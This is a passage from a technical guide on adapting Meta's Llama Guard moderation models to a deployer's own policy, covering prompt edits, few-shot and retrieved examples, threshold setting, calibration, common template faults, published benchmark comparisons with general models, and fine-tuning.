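None of the scores reaches 0.5. The longer guideline shifted the odds substantially, but it both named the competitors and widened the rule from engaging with them to mentioning them, so the scores can't show which change mattered. The wider rule also covers questions the bank presumably wants to answer, such as when a customer asks how to move savings from Goldman Sachs to JP Morgan.

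The note helps even less in practice. Its first sentence gives the fact that Goldman Sachs competes with JP Morgan, but its second begins "Thus, the conversation engages with financial institutions that compete", which practically states the verdict. Someone has to judge the conversation before writing that sentence, which leaves the bank little use for a guard model. Even with the answer in the prompt, Llama Guard 2 still favoured "safe" by four to one. It's unclear whether the team member combined the note with the longer guideline or with the original.

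The team member made four suggestions for categories like this one:

- Fine-tune the model on the deployer's taxonomy, if necessary with synthetic data.
- Write more informative guidelines and choose a different threshold.
- Retrieve outside information for categories that depend on current facts.
- Use chain-of-thought, which means adding intermediate reasoning before the verdict. The note was an example of this.

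Llama Guard outputs its verdict first, so any reasoning has to come from a person or another model. A more realistic note would contain only facts. For example, a program could look up every company named in the message and note which ones compete with the bank, leaving the judgement to Llama Guard. The thread includes no test of this.

Lowering the threshold is the easiest suggestion to try. With the longer guideline, a threshold of 0.1 would catch the Goldman Sachs question. But the thread includes no scores for allowed messages. If the customer's earlier question about savings rates also scores 0.12, that threshold would block it, and the bank's chatbot could no longer discuss savings. To spot competitors' names, a word list would take less computation and be more reliable than any of these prompts. The guard model is useful for the rest of the rule, such as distinguishing a request for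 a comparison from a request for a transfer.

### Adding examples

Few-shot prompting gives the model labelled examples as well as a rule. Inan and colleagues use two to four examples for each category, mixing unsafe examples with hard negatives, which are safe examples that resemble unsafe ones. Guardrails AI's documentation has a good pair for a drug category. One message asks how to get weeds out of a garbage bag after cutting the lawn, and the other asks how to get weed for when cutting the lawn.

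Inan and colleagues don't show where in the prompt the examples go or how to mark their labels. A user asked Meta for the template in *Release few-shot prompting example* on Hugging Face, and the thread has no reply. Meta does not appear to have published the template from the paper's experiments. The closest official material is a notebook on customising Llama Guard 3, which covers few-shot prompting and which the 1B model card links to. Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 4 also mentions few-shot prompting as a use of the category list, which suggests placing the examples there, under their guideline. For the bank, that could look like this:

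```
S15: Competitors.
Users should not ask for, and AI models should not give, comparisons
with another bank's products.
Violates S15: "Would Goldman Sachs pay me more on my savings?"
Violates S15: "Which bank has a better card than yours?"
Allowed: "How do I move my savings from Goldman Sachs to you?"
Allowed: "Which of your cards has the lowest fee?"
```

The second violation names no competitor, while the first allowed message does, which makes it harder for the model to treat a bank's name as the violation. This is only one possible layout, and the deployer should test it against others.

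Examples reduce the space left for the conversation. Meta's long-form list of 14 categories has about 480 words, or roughly 650 tokens. If each example takes 60 tokens, two per category add 1,680 tokens to every prompt, and four add 3,360. The OGX tutorial by fips-agents limits Llama Guard 4 to 4,096 tokens per request, and Inan and colleagues trained the first version on sequences of at most that length. With four examples per category, the guidelines and examples would take up about 4,000 tokens, leaving almost no room for the conversation. Examples of chatbot replies are longer because each one needs the user's message for context.

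A deployer can save space in the prompt by giving examples only for the categories it rewrote or added. Processing time is easier to reduce, using prefix caching, which the tutorial's setup turns on. Prefix caching stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin the same way. The category list and its examples come before the conversation, so the server rarely has to process them again.

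### Retrieving examples for each message

A deployer with hundreds of labelled cases can't fit them all into a prompt, but it can select the most relevant ones for each message. Researchers at Meta built such a system, as Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, describe. It works in four steps:

1. An embedding model converts the incoming message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
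2. A search program compares those numbers with a library of labelled messages and retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. Each comes with a short explanation of its label.
3. The system puts the four examples into the prompt with the message.
4. A classifier built on Llama 3 8B scores the message in the same way as Llama Guard.

When moderators find a new kind of violation, they can add it to the library, and the change takes effect within minutes to hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that retraining takes days to weeks.

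In a test on prompts for image generators, a classifier trained on one dataset, with a library of examples from that dataset, reached an AUPRC of only 0.229 on another dataset, I2P++. When the classifier could draw on 1,691 examples from outside the training data, the score rose to 0.791 with no change to the weights. On a dataset closer to the training data, it rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

These gains are probably larger than most deployers would see. The new examples came from the validation portions of the same datasets as the test messages. In I2P++, the unsafe messages are prompts for image generators, while the safe ones are photo captions. A classifier could learn from the retrieved examples to tell captions from prompts, which is easier than telling safe from unsafe. Chen and colleagues had also fine-tuned their classifier to use retrieved examples, with written reasoning that referred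 to them, and an unmodified Llama Guard hasn't been trained to do this.

*CARO* (2026) argues that Class-RAG adapts poorly to messages unlike any in its library, because it can draw comparisons only with stored cases. It makes the same objection to systems in which the model decides when to search, since they also search a fixed database. *CARO* instead relies on analogies that the model generates for each message. For a deployer, though, a fixed library has the advantage that staff have reviewed every example in it. Its gaps are also easy to find, since a message far from every stored example is a good candidate for human review.

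Retrieved examples make prompt caching less effective because they differ for each message. The deployer can limit this effect by placing the examples after the category list, just before the conversation.

### Choosing a threshold

The deployer chooses the threshold on the tuning part of its test set. Suppose that part contains 1,000 allowed messages and 100 violations, and the deployer accepts a false positive rate of 1%:

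1. Run every message through the final prompt and record its score.
2. Sort the allowed messages by score and take the eleventh-highest as the threshold. At most ten allowed messages then score above it.
3. Count the violations above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.09 and 70 violations exceed it, recall is 0.70.
4. Run the untouched part of the test set once, with the same prompt and threshold, and report those results.

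If a recall of 0.70 is too low, the deployer has to either adjust the threshold and accept more false alarms, or improve the prompt.

Each prompt edit requires a new threshold, because the edit changes the scores of allowed messages as well as violations. In the JP Morgan example, one rewrite raised the same question's score from 0.020 to 0.148. If a rewrite raises the scores of allowed messages by a similar factor, a threshold of 0.09 that used to flag 1% of them could flag many more. Comparing two prompts at one fixed threshold can therefore favour the prompt with higher scores overall, even if it separates violations from allowed messages no better. It's fairer to set each prompt's threshold to give the same false positive rate and then compare recall.

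A new category may also need a much lower threshold than the default categories do. If all the categories are in one prompt, the bank would have to apply a threshold of 0.1 to Violent Crimes and everything else to catch questions about competitors. It can avoid this by putting the competitor rule in a separate prompt with its own threshold, but the model then has to run twice on each message.

### Reading the score as a probability

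A deployer could calculate a threshold from costs alone if the score were an accurate probability. With a cost C for a missed violation and a cost A for a false alarm, it should flag a message when the expected cost of letting it through is higher:

threshold = A / (A + C)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning about 10% of the messages with a score of 0.1 are violations.

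Llama Guard's scores don't meet that condition, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found. They tested nine guard models on public datasets and measured the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the verdicts into bins by the model's confidence in them and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

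ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If a bin holds 60% of the verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, but only 75% of them are correct, that bin adds 0.6 × 0.20, or 12 percentage points, to the total. Liu and colleagues treat a total above 10% as poor.

| Model | Average error on users' messages (range) | Average error on replies (range) |
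|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0 to 68.1) | 22.7% (14.2 to 29.1) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% (12.2 to 34.7) | 23.2% (12.8 to 29.9) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6 to 33.4) | 24.0% (11.1 to 32.3) |

Newer versions of Llama Guard improved on users' messages but not on replies. Liu and colleagues' plots show that Llama Guard 1 and 3 gave most verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, far above their accuracy. Some of this gap may arise because the datasets' labels follow policies different from Meta's, so a model that confidently applies Meta's definitions looks overconfident. A deployer with its own policy could see the same problem. Llama Guard 4 came out after the study.

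The error also varied with the chatbot that wrote the replies. For Llama Guard 3, it ranged from 17.1% on Qwen's replies to 36.5% on Koala's. A deployer that switches chatbots should therefore recheck its threshold, even if the policy and the guard model stay the same.

Liu and colleagues tested ways to correct the scores without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on labelled data, which makes extreme scores more moderate. It worked better for replies. Contextual calibration worked well for users' messages and needs no labelled data. It measures the score that the prompt gives to an input without content, such as "N/A", and subtracts that bias:

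corrected log-odds = log-odds of the message − log-odds of the empty input

Here the log-odds are ln(score / (1 − score)). Neither correction changes how a given prompt ranks messages, so neither helps the model separate violations from allowed messages. A deployer that sets its threshold on labelled data gains little from them. Contextual calibration could still give a rough starting point after a prompt edit, before anyone has labelled messages for the new rule.

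### Common faults and their signs

A prompt can look right in the deployer's code but reach the model in the wrong form. In *Seems not working correctly?*, jamie-de reported that Llama Guard labelled requests such as "Tell me how to make bombs" as safe and gave illogical categories for its few "unsafe" verdicts. This happened because jamie-de hadn't applied the template correctly. Templates also aren't interchangeable between versions. Meta's templates for the first Llama Guard and Llama Guard 4 put different markers around the instructions, and the Llama Guard 3 template includes an image marker that Meta tells deployers to remove for text-only use.

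| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong template, or a server that applies the template a second time | Plainly harmful requests come back "safe"; codes make no sense | Compare the final prompt with Meta's template for that version |
| Template ignores an argument | Scores are identical before and after an edit | Search the final prompt for the new wording |
| Unfilled placeholder | Variable names or braces in the final prompt | Log one prompt for a user's message and one for a reply |
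| Overlap with a removed category | Newly allowed content comes back "unsafe" under another code | Count the codes returned for the removed category's test messages |
| No room for the input | The server returns errors instead of verdicts | Limit the output length; fips-agents use 128 tokens |
| Codes out of step with the application | The right messages trigger the wrong action or explanation | Send one known violation per category through the whole product |

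Mismatched codes are easy to miss because the safe or unsafe verdict is still correct. They can result from an upgrade as well as an edit. The first Llama Guard's codes begin with "O" instead of "S". Llama Guard 2 has no Defamation category, so its S9 is Hate, while S9 in Llama Guard 3 is Indiscriminate Weapons. If an application sends S9 content to a security team, that team would get weapons content with version 3 but hate speech with version 2.

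Software between the model and the application can also change the codes. Llama Stack's moderation service once translated Llama Guard's categories into names compatible with OpenAI's service. Its developers then switched to returning the guard model's own categories, which broke that compatibility. Mozilla.ai's wrapper passes on an unknown code such as S15 but leaves its description empty. The simplest way to prevent mismatches is to keep each category's code, name, guideline and resulting action in one file, and to generate both the prompt and the application's lookup table from it.

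## How well changes to the prompt work, with and without examples

Published tests suggest that how well Llama Guard follows an edited prompt depends largely on how far the new policy is from the one used in training. The first Llama Guard performed almost as well as OpenAI's moderation tool when given OpenAI's categories, which resemble its own, and slightly better than the tool when also given a few examples. But Llama Guard 3 missed 45% of violations of a financial services policy, while a general chat model of the same size missed 17%.

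### Meta's test with OpenAI's categories

Inan and colleagues tested the first Llama Guard on 1,680 user messages labeled according to the taxonomy of OpenAI's moderation service. That taxonomy covers hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with subcategories such as threats and sexual content about minors.

| Set-up | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard without adaptation | 0.837 |
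| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with the descriptions and two to four examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.856 |

The new categories added 0.010 and the examples another 0.025. Inan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone adapts the model effectively and takes few resources compared with fine-tuning.

The gain of 0.010 is weak evidence of how well Llama Guard handles new categories, because it already scored 0.837 without them. Most of what OpenAI forbids also violates one of Llama Guard's own six categories. If 90 of the 100 violations in a test set fall under categories that a model knows from training, a model that ignores the new list can still catch those 90, and the list matters only for the other ten. Nearly all violations of a bank's rule about competitors would fall outside the categories Llama Guard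 knows, and this test hardly measures such violations. The gain is also small enough that chance may account for some of it, and the paper gives no margin of error.

These are any-category scores. The results were lower when Inan and colleagues scored each category against all other messages. Llama Guard did not distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. Its own taxonomy also has no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content about minors.

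Overlapping definitions explain some of this loss, but the model may also be reacting to harmful content in general rather than only to the listed categories. A model that followed its prompt closely would label a violent message "safe" if the prompt listed only harassment. Even with its own categories, Llama Guard's AUPRC for user messages ranged from 0.692 for Sexual Content to 0.944 for Regulated or Controlled Substances.

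Adding examples also narrowed the gaps for individual categories. The paper doesn't state where the examples came from. If they came from the same collection as the test messages, they may have shown the model how OpenAI's labellers treat borderline cases, or just what typical messages in the collection look like. A deployer that takes examples from its own labelled messages would get both benefits. However, these results cover only one dataset and the first version of the model, and there appears to be no comparable published test of examples with Llama Guard 2, 3 or 4.

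Inan and colleagues also tested Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 messages from real conversations with chatbots. With a short description of ToxicChat's policy in the prompt, Llama Guard scored 0.626, ahead of OpenAI's tool at 0.588 and Perspective API at 0.532. None of the three had trained on ToxicChat, so Llama Guard transferred to this dataset better than the other two. The paper doesn't report a score with Llama Guard's default categories, so we can't tell how much the new description contributed.

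### Llama Guard 2 on other policies

Meta added synthetic examples to Llama Guard 2's training to make it follow changed policies more closely. Featherless AI's *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, a summary of the model, reports a better trade-off between F1 and false positives on OpenAI's moderation data and on XSTest. In celmore25's discussion thread, Meta's team said the model also adapts better to the taxonomy of BeaverTails, another public moderation dataset.

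All three datasets concern familiar kinds of harm. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, along with harmful ones that resemble them. A good score shows that a model avoids false alarms, but the test doesn't require it to learn a new rule. According to Meta's model card, Llama Guard 3 has the same F1 on XSTest as version 2, with fewer false positives.

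The first version's results on Llama Guard 2's test set are more informative because that set follows a newer taxonomy. The model's AUPRC on replies fell by about 0.10, but its F1 fell much further, from 0.884 in Inan and colleagues' paper to 0.665 in the figures that Featherless AI reproduces.

F1 depends on the threshold, so its larger fall suggests that the old threshold suited the new policy badly, although a different share of violations in the test set could also contribute. It is unclear which category list the older model had in its prompt, but in either case the result supports choosing a new threshold after a change of policy.

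### Guard models compared with general models

The most detailed test of unfamiliar policies is in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, by Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied calibration. They compared five guard models with instruction-tuned models, which are general chat models trained to follow instructions. The guard models included two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian.

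They call a policy "seen" if a guard model trained on it and "unseen" if the model first meets it in the prompt. The seen policy is the MLCommons taxonomy, on which Meta based Llama Guard's default categories. The main comparison uses four sets of user messages:

| Test set | Messages | Categories | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 1,204, all violations | 14, the same names as Llama Guard's defaults | Seen |
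| Aegis 2.0 | About 1,960 | 12, including violence, weapons, threats and profanity | Seen |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939, all violations | 12, from illegal activity to treating a chatbot as human | Mixed |
| FinancialRisk | 2,333 | 8, including misconduct and impartiality in financial services | Unseen |

For each guard model, the researchers kept the developer's official prompt but replaced the category text with the test set's categories and guidelines. The general models received the same information in a prompt that asked for a verdict and category codes in a fixed format. None of the prompts contained labelled examples. Llama Guard received all the categories at once, while ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian checked one at a time. If any check found a violation, the message counted as unsafe.

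These are the results for the safe or unsafe verdict, with each guard model above its general counterpart:

| Model | AILuminate recall | Aegis F1 | Do-Not-Answer recall | FinancialRisk precision | FinancialRisk recall | FinancialRisk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
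| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
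| Granite 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 fell from 0.77 on Aegis to 0.65 on FinancialRisk, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 0.83 to 0.81. But Llama Guard already missed many more violations than the general model on Aegis, with a recall of 0.66 against 0.90. The recall gap was only slightly wider on FinancialRisk (0.55 against 0.83).

Precision changed more. On Aegis, 93% of Llama Guard's flags were correct, compared with 77% of the general model's. On FinancialRisk, the figures were 80% and 79%. A deployer with a familiar policy could accept Llama Guard's extra misses because fewer of its flags were false alarms, but on the financial policy it still missed more and its flags were barely more often correct.

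Lowering the threshold would raise Llama Guard's recall, but probably wouldn't close the gap with the general model. Llama Guard would have to catch another 28% of violations at nearly the same precision as the first 55%, and precision usually falls as the threshold is lowered. Liu and colleagues don't report AUPRC, so this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

Recall alone isn't enough to judge a model. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the small general model, caught 99% of violations in AILuminate and 95% in Do-Not-Answer, but neither set contains any allowed messages, so neither can measure false positives. On FinancialRisk, the model had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.38. Those figures imply that at most about 900 of the set's 2,333 messages, or 39%, are violations. A program that flagged every message would have a precision of up to 0.39 and an F1 of up to 0.56. The small model's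 F1 of 0.54 is no better than that upper limit, and Llama Guard 3 1B's 0.58 is barely better.

Given the same limit and each model's precision and recall, Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged at most about 9% of the allowed messages in FinancialRisk, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at most about 14%. If 1% of a product's messages were violations and these rates held, only about 6% of either model's flags would be correct. Real traffic may contain fewer borderline messages than the test set, which would make more of the flags correct. Even so, an F1 of 0.81 doesn't mean Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is ready to block customers' messages automatically.

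### Problems with the comparison

Some numbers in Liu and colleagues' text differ from those in their tables, and the tables don't fully support two of their general claims.

| Statement in the text | Figures in the tables |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 for verdicts falls from 0.76 on Aegis to 0.62 on FinancialRisk | It falls from 0.77 to 0.65 |
| Its F1 for naming the violated category falls from 0.47 to 0.38 | It rises from 0.51 to 0.53 |
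| Guard models lose more than 24 points of F1 between seen and unseen policies, in some cases | The largest loss from Aegis to FinancialRisk is 19 points, for ShieldGemma 2B |
| General models consistently outperform guard models on unseen policies | On FinancialRisk they win four of five comparisons on verdicts, but only one of five on naming the category |

The tables are probably more reliable than the text. For example, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.55 give an F1 of 0.65, which matches the table. The general 8B model leads on verdicts either way, by 16 points in the table and by 19 with the figure in the text.

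The result is less clear for naming the violated category. On FinancialRisk, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.53 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.50. Llama Guard was right on 74% of the category codes it attached to violations, but it found only 41% of the codes it should have. Llama 3.1 found 64%, but only 41% of its codes were correct. If a bank sends misconduct to its compliance team and personal data to its privacy team, Llama 3.1 would send them more of the right cases, along with many wrong ones.

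On Do-Not-Answer, the general model also scored higher at naming categories, 0.42 to 0.33. All five general models outscored their guard counterparts there. Which type of model names categories better therefore depends on the policy, and a deployer that needs the category codes should test them separately from the verdicts.

Liu and colleagues suggest that guard training may cause a model to overfit, meaning that it learns the training policy too specifically to apply others. Comparing Llama Guard 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can't establish this, because one received guard training and the other general instruction training from the same base model. The guard may never have had the other's ability to follow instructions. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian give better evidence, because their developers started from instruction-tuned models. Both sizes of ShieldGemma lost at least ten points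 of F1 on FinancialRisk relative to their starting models, while Granite Guardian lost three. The size of the loss evidently varies with the training method.

Liu and colleagues didn't run Llama Guard on FinancialRisk with its default categories, which is the most important gap for a deployer. Llama Guard's score of 0.65 could be a large improvement over the defaults, no improvement, or a decline. Meta's test on OpenAI's data includes this baseline, but its policy is of a more familiar kind than FinancialRisk's, so neither study measures how much a new category list helps on unfamiliar rules.

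The comparison covers only English user messages, so it doesn't show how well Liama Guard would apply a financial policy to a chatbot's replies. Liu and colleagues also sampled each output at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the labels partly random. A message with a classifier score of 0.4 would be labeled "unsafe" about a third of the time, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would always label it safe. This randomness mainly affects borderline messages and is unlikely to explain a 28-point difference in recall.

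### Which violations Llama Guard missed

The misses were very uneven. On FinancialRisk, Liu and colleagues report these false negative rates by category:

| Category | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual narrative | 74% | 29% |
| Inappropriate language | 73% | 0% |
| Financial services impartiality | 63% | 39% |
| Confidential disclosure | 61% | 30% |
| Defamation | 47% | 0% |
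| Financial services misconduct | 29% | 2% |
| Personal information | 23% | 13% |
| Social media headline risk | 20% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the highest miss rates to how much those categories differ from the MLCommons taxonomy. Several rows in the table fit this explanation. Llama Guard has no default category for impartiality in financial services, while personal information overlaps with its Privacy category. But Llama Guard missed almost half of the defamation violations, even though defamation is a default category.

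Do-Not-Answer contains clearer exceptions. Llama Guard missed 74% of violations for hate speech and 71% for adult content, although both have close equivalents among its default categories. It missed 42% for mental health and overreliance on chatbots, and 18% for help with disinformation campaigns, which has no close equivalent.

One possible reason is that a category with a familiar name can cover different content. In Do-Not-Answer, the hate speech category covers toxic language in general, while Llama Guard's Hate category concerns protected characteristics. A request for a crude insult could fall under the first definition but not the second. If Llama Guard applies the definition it learned in training, it will miss such requests even when the new guideline is in the prompt. The general model missed only 9% of hate speech violations and no adult content violations.

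Llama Guard's highest miss rates in Do-Not-Answer were 92% for misleading information and 87% for leaks of sensitive information about organisations or governments. It missed only 8% of violations in the illegal activity category. Messages in the first two categories can look like ordinary questions, which may make them hard for a model that has learned to recognise crime, abuse and explicit content. When a message asks for help with an illegal activity, its purpose is often clear from the wording.

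Some false alarms on FinancialRisk came from the same categories as the misses. When Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged an allowed message, the codes it gave were mostly for impartiality (82 of 115) or misconduct (29), yet it also missed 63% of impartiality violations. A lower threshold would reduce the misses but increase the false alarms. A clearer guideline and a few hard negatives are more promising for a category like this, although the study didn't test either.

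Liu and colleagues also tried two other unfamiliar policies. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 68% of 900 requests that violated principles of medical ethics, and 61% of 4,395 that violated rules drawn from government regulations and company policies. Its F1 for naming the medical category was only 0.30. Both sets contain only violations, so the results don't measure how many legitimate medical or legal questions the model would block. There is also no result for the general 8B model on either set.

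The FinancialRisk set is an updated version of one that Gehrmann and colleagues built for a 2025 study of generative AI in financial services. Its eight categories came from red-teaming exercises, in which testers tried to provoke failures in financial applications. Liu and colleagues cite that study as earlier evidence that guard models generalise poorly to new policies. The two studies share several authors and nearly the same data, so they are not fully independent evidence.

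*GuardSet-X* (2025) benchmarks 19 guard models on policies from several domains. Many of the models had very different F1 scores from one risk category to another. Newer models covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones. A deployer that upgrades its guard model should therefore rerun the tests for every category, including those whose text it hasn't changed.

### Rules that have little to do with harm

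Many company rules forbid things that are harmless elsewhere. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind for AI agents that use websites. Each case pairs a rule with a written list of the agent's actions, such as clicking a link or submitting a form. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without an earlier confirmation step. The benchmark has about 60,000 pairs, and 42.4% are violations.

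All four versions of Llama Guard performed about as well as a program that gives the same answer every time:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 42.6% | 0.596 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 57.5% | 0.002 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.5% | 0.595 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.4% | 0.595 |
| Always "violation" | 42.4% | 0.596 |
| Always "no violation" | 57.6% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.5% | 0.422 |
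| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 90.5% | 0.888 |

The two rows for constant answers follow from the share of violations. If 42.4% of the cases are violations, always answering "violation" gives a precision of 0.424, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.596. The first, third and fourth versions of Llama Guard match these scores almost exactly, while Llama Guard 2 matches the scores for always answering "no violation". F1 is misleading here because always answering "violation" scores higher than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though that model got two thirds of the cases right.

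It's harder to tell why Llama Guard failed. Wen and colleagues don't give the prompt they used for it, so the rule may not have been in Llama Guard's expected format. An early section of their paper also says that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often labelled clear violations "safe", but the scores imply that both models flagged nearly everything. An error in converting "safe" and "unsafe" into the benchmark's labels could cause this mismatch.

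Some of the labels are wrong, since human reviewers agreed with only 89.8% of a sample, but these errors can't explain Llama Guard's near-constant answers. The test is good evidence that Llama Guard doesn't work on such rules without careful preparation, but weak evidence of how well it could work with a well-written prompt.

The general models' results suggest that size matters too. The 8B model was right in 66.5% of cases and the 70B model in 90.5%. Gemma 3 12B, a general model as large as Llama Guard 4, reached 89.6%, so a model of that size can handle this kind of rule without special training for it.

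### Images whose correct verdict depends on the policy

The image benchmark from Song and colleagues pairs policies that require opposite verdicts. One policy, for sharing photos on social media, allows recognisable faces but blocks identity documents. Another, for street photography in map services, also blocks faces, so an ordinary selfie is safe under the first policy and unsafe under the second.

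Llama Guard 4's pair score, averaged over images and risk categories, was 1.6 out of 100, far below the 25 expected from random guessing. The model must have given the same verdict under both policies almost every time.

| Part of the benchmark | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the main set | 52.0% | 29.2 | 2.0 |
| Policies held back from training Song and colleagues' own model | 50.7% | 9.9 | 1.1 |
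| Average | 51.4% | 19.6 | 1.6 |

Llama Guard 4 was not trained on either set of policies. Its accuracy on the main set was higher in some categories, such as text in images (88%) and copyright and brands (81%), but a model can get these scores by answering "safe". A small general model that hardly ever flagged anything scored 100% in both. On nudity, where more images violated the policy, Llama Guard 4 was right only 35% of the time.

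The pair score reflects both a failure to follow policies and a weakness on images. On UnsafeBench, a set of ordinary harmful and harmless images, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of only 7.1, so it often failed to flag harmful images even when the policy wasn't reversed. Song and colleagues' seven-policy prompt also requires a "true" or "false" answer, which differs from the format Llama Guard was trained to use. A deployer that changes one text category in Meta's template might get better results.

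General models also scored poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of similar size, had a pair score of 4.8, and the 72B version scored 27.4. The best general model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6. Replacing Llama Guard with a small general model would bring little improvement on this task, unlike on financial text.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, which applied five policies to one set of images. The policies range from permitting everything to forbidding even a kiss. An unspecified version of Llama Guard scored 100% under the most permissive policy, where "safe" is always correct. Its F1 was 42.4 under the second-strictest policy, which is close to common social norms, and zero under the other three.

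Under the strictest policy, 59% of the images were violations, and Llama Guard caught none of them (an F1 of zero). It caught some violations under the second-strictest policy, so its verdicts did vary with the policy text. But a stricter policy should have led to more flags, and it led to no correct ones. Piao and colleagues say that a deployer can exempt categories in Llama Guard but must retrain it for structural changes. Their description is more pessimistic than Meta's and closer to the results on images.

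### What to expect from each type of change

The published evidence is strongest for new categories and weakest for the simpler edits that many deployers will make first.

| Change to the prompt | Closest published result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a category | Meta trained the first Llama Guard on examples with deleted categories | Verdicts on a category's violations before and after its removal |
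| Reword a guideline | Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100 on images with opposite correct verdicts | The same test with text |
| Add a category close to the defaults | OpenAI's categories raised AUPRC by 0.010, and examples by another 0.025 | Later versions with examples |
| Add a category far from the defaults | Llama Guard 3 8B missed 61% to 74% of violations in the four hardest financial categories | The same messages with the default categories, and with examples |

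Removing a category is the safest edit because Llama Guard's training included prompts with categories removed. No published study appears to measure how completely the model stops flagging the removed content or whether its verdicts on the remaining categories change. A deployer can measure both with the test messages it already has.

Rewording the guideline is simple but may not work, because the model may keep using the definition it learned. It would then miss the additional violations if the new guideline forbids more than the old one, or flag content that is now allowed if it forbids less. celmore25's competitor rule is a small example of missed violations, since the score stayed far below 0.5 even with the longer guideline. With the cannabis seller's exemption, the model could continue to flag allowed content. No published test of Llama Guard appears to measure either effect on a set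 of text messages with reversed labels.

Editing the prompt is a reasonable first attempt for a new category close to the defaults. Llama Guard 3 8B still missed 20% to 29% of violations in the three financial categories it handled best, so the deployer needs to check whether that is acceptable. Adding examples is also worth testing, because they improved results more than category descriptions did in Meta's experiment.

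For a category unrelated to the defaults, the deployer should expect a prompt edit to fail unless its own tests show otherwise. The deployer can fill the main gap in the published evidence by running the same messages through three prompts: the default categories, the new categories, and the new categories with examples. If the first two give similar recall at the same false positive rate, the new text adds little. Running a general model of similar size on the same messages would also show whether the problem is the rule itself or Llama Guard's training.

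## Fine-tuning on the deployer's own labels

If the model still misses too many violations after the deployer edits the prompt, adds examples and resets the threshold, the next option is fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning was the first remedy Meta's team suggested to celmore25 for the rule about competitors. It usually improves a model on the policy in its training data, but the model may then follow other policies less well, including later versions of the deployer's own.

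The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect labelled messages for training and keep them apart from the test set.
2. Turn each message into a complete prompt, including the policy, followed by the correct verdict.
3. Add copies of the same messages with a different policy, and change the label where the new policy requires it.
4. Choose between training all the weights and LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones.
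5. Train, and check the model regularly on the tuning part of the test set.
6. Retest the result on the new policy, on the old categories, and on policies that the training data did not contain.

### Collecting and checking the labels

The training set needs violations, hard negatives and ordinary messages for each category the deployer wants to change. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* recommends giving labellers written instructions that name the categories and include plenty of examples, and having two or three people review each label. In ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that Meta used to test fine-tuning, messages are labelled toxic only if at least three annotators agree.

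Repeat reviews matter because labelling errors affect the rarer label most. Suppose a training set has 1,000 allowed messages and 100 violations, and the labellers get 5% of each wrong. They then mark 50 allowed messages and 95 violations as "unsafe", so a third of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, and the model learns to flag allowed content. A second reviewer who checks only those 145 messages can correct most of the errors. The 5 violations marked "safe" would remain, but they make up only about 0.5% of the "safe" labels.

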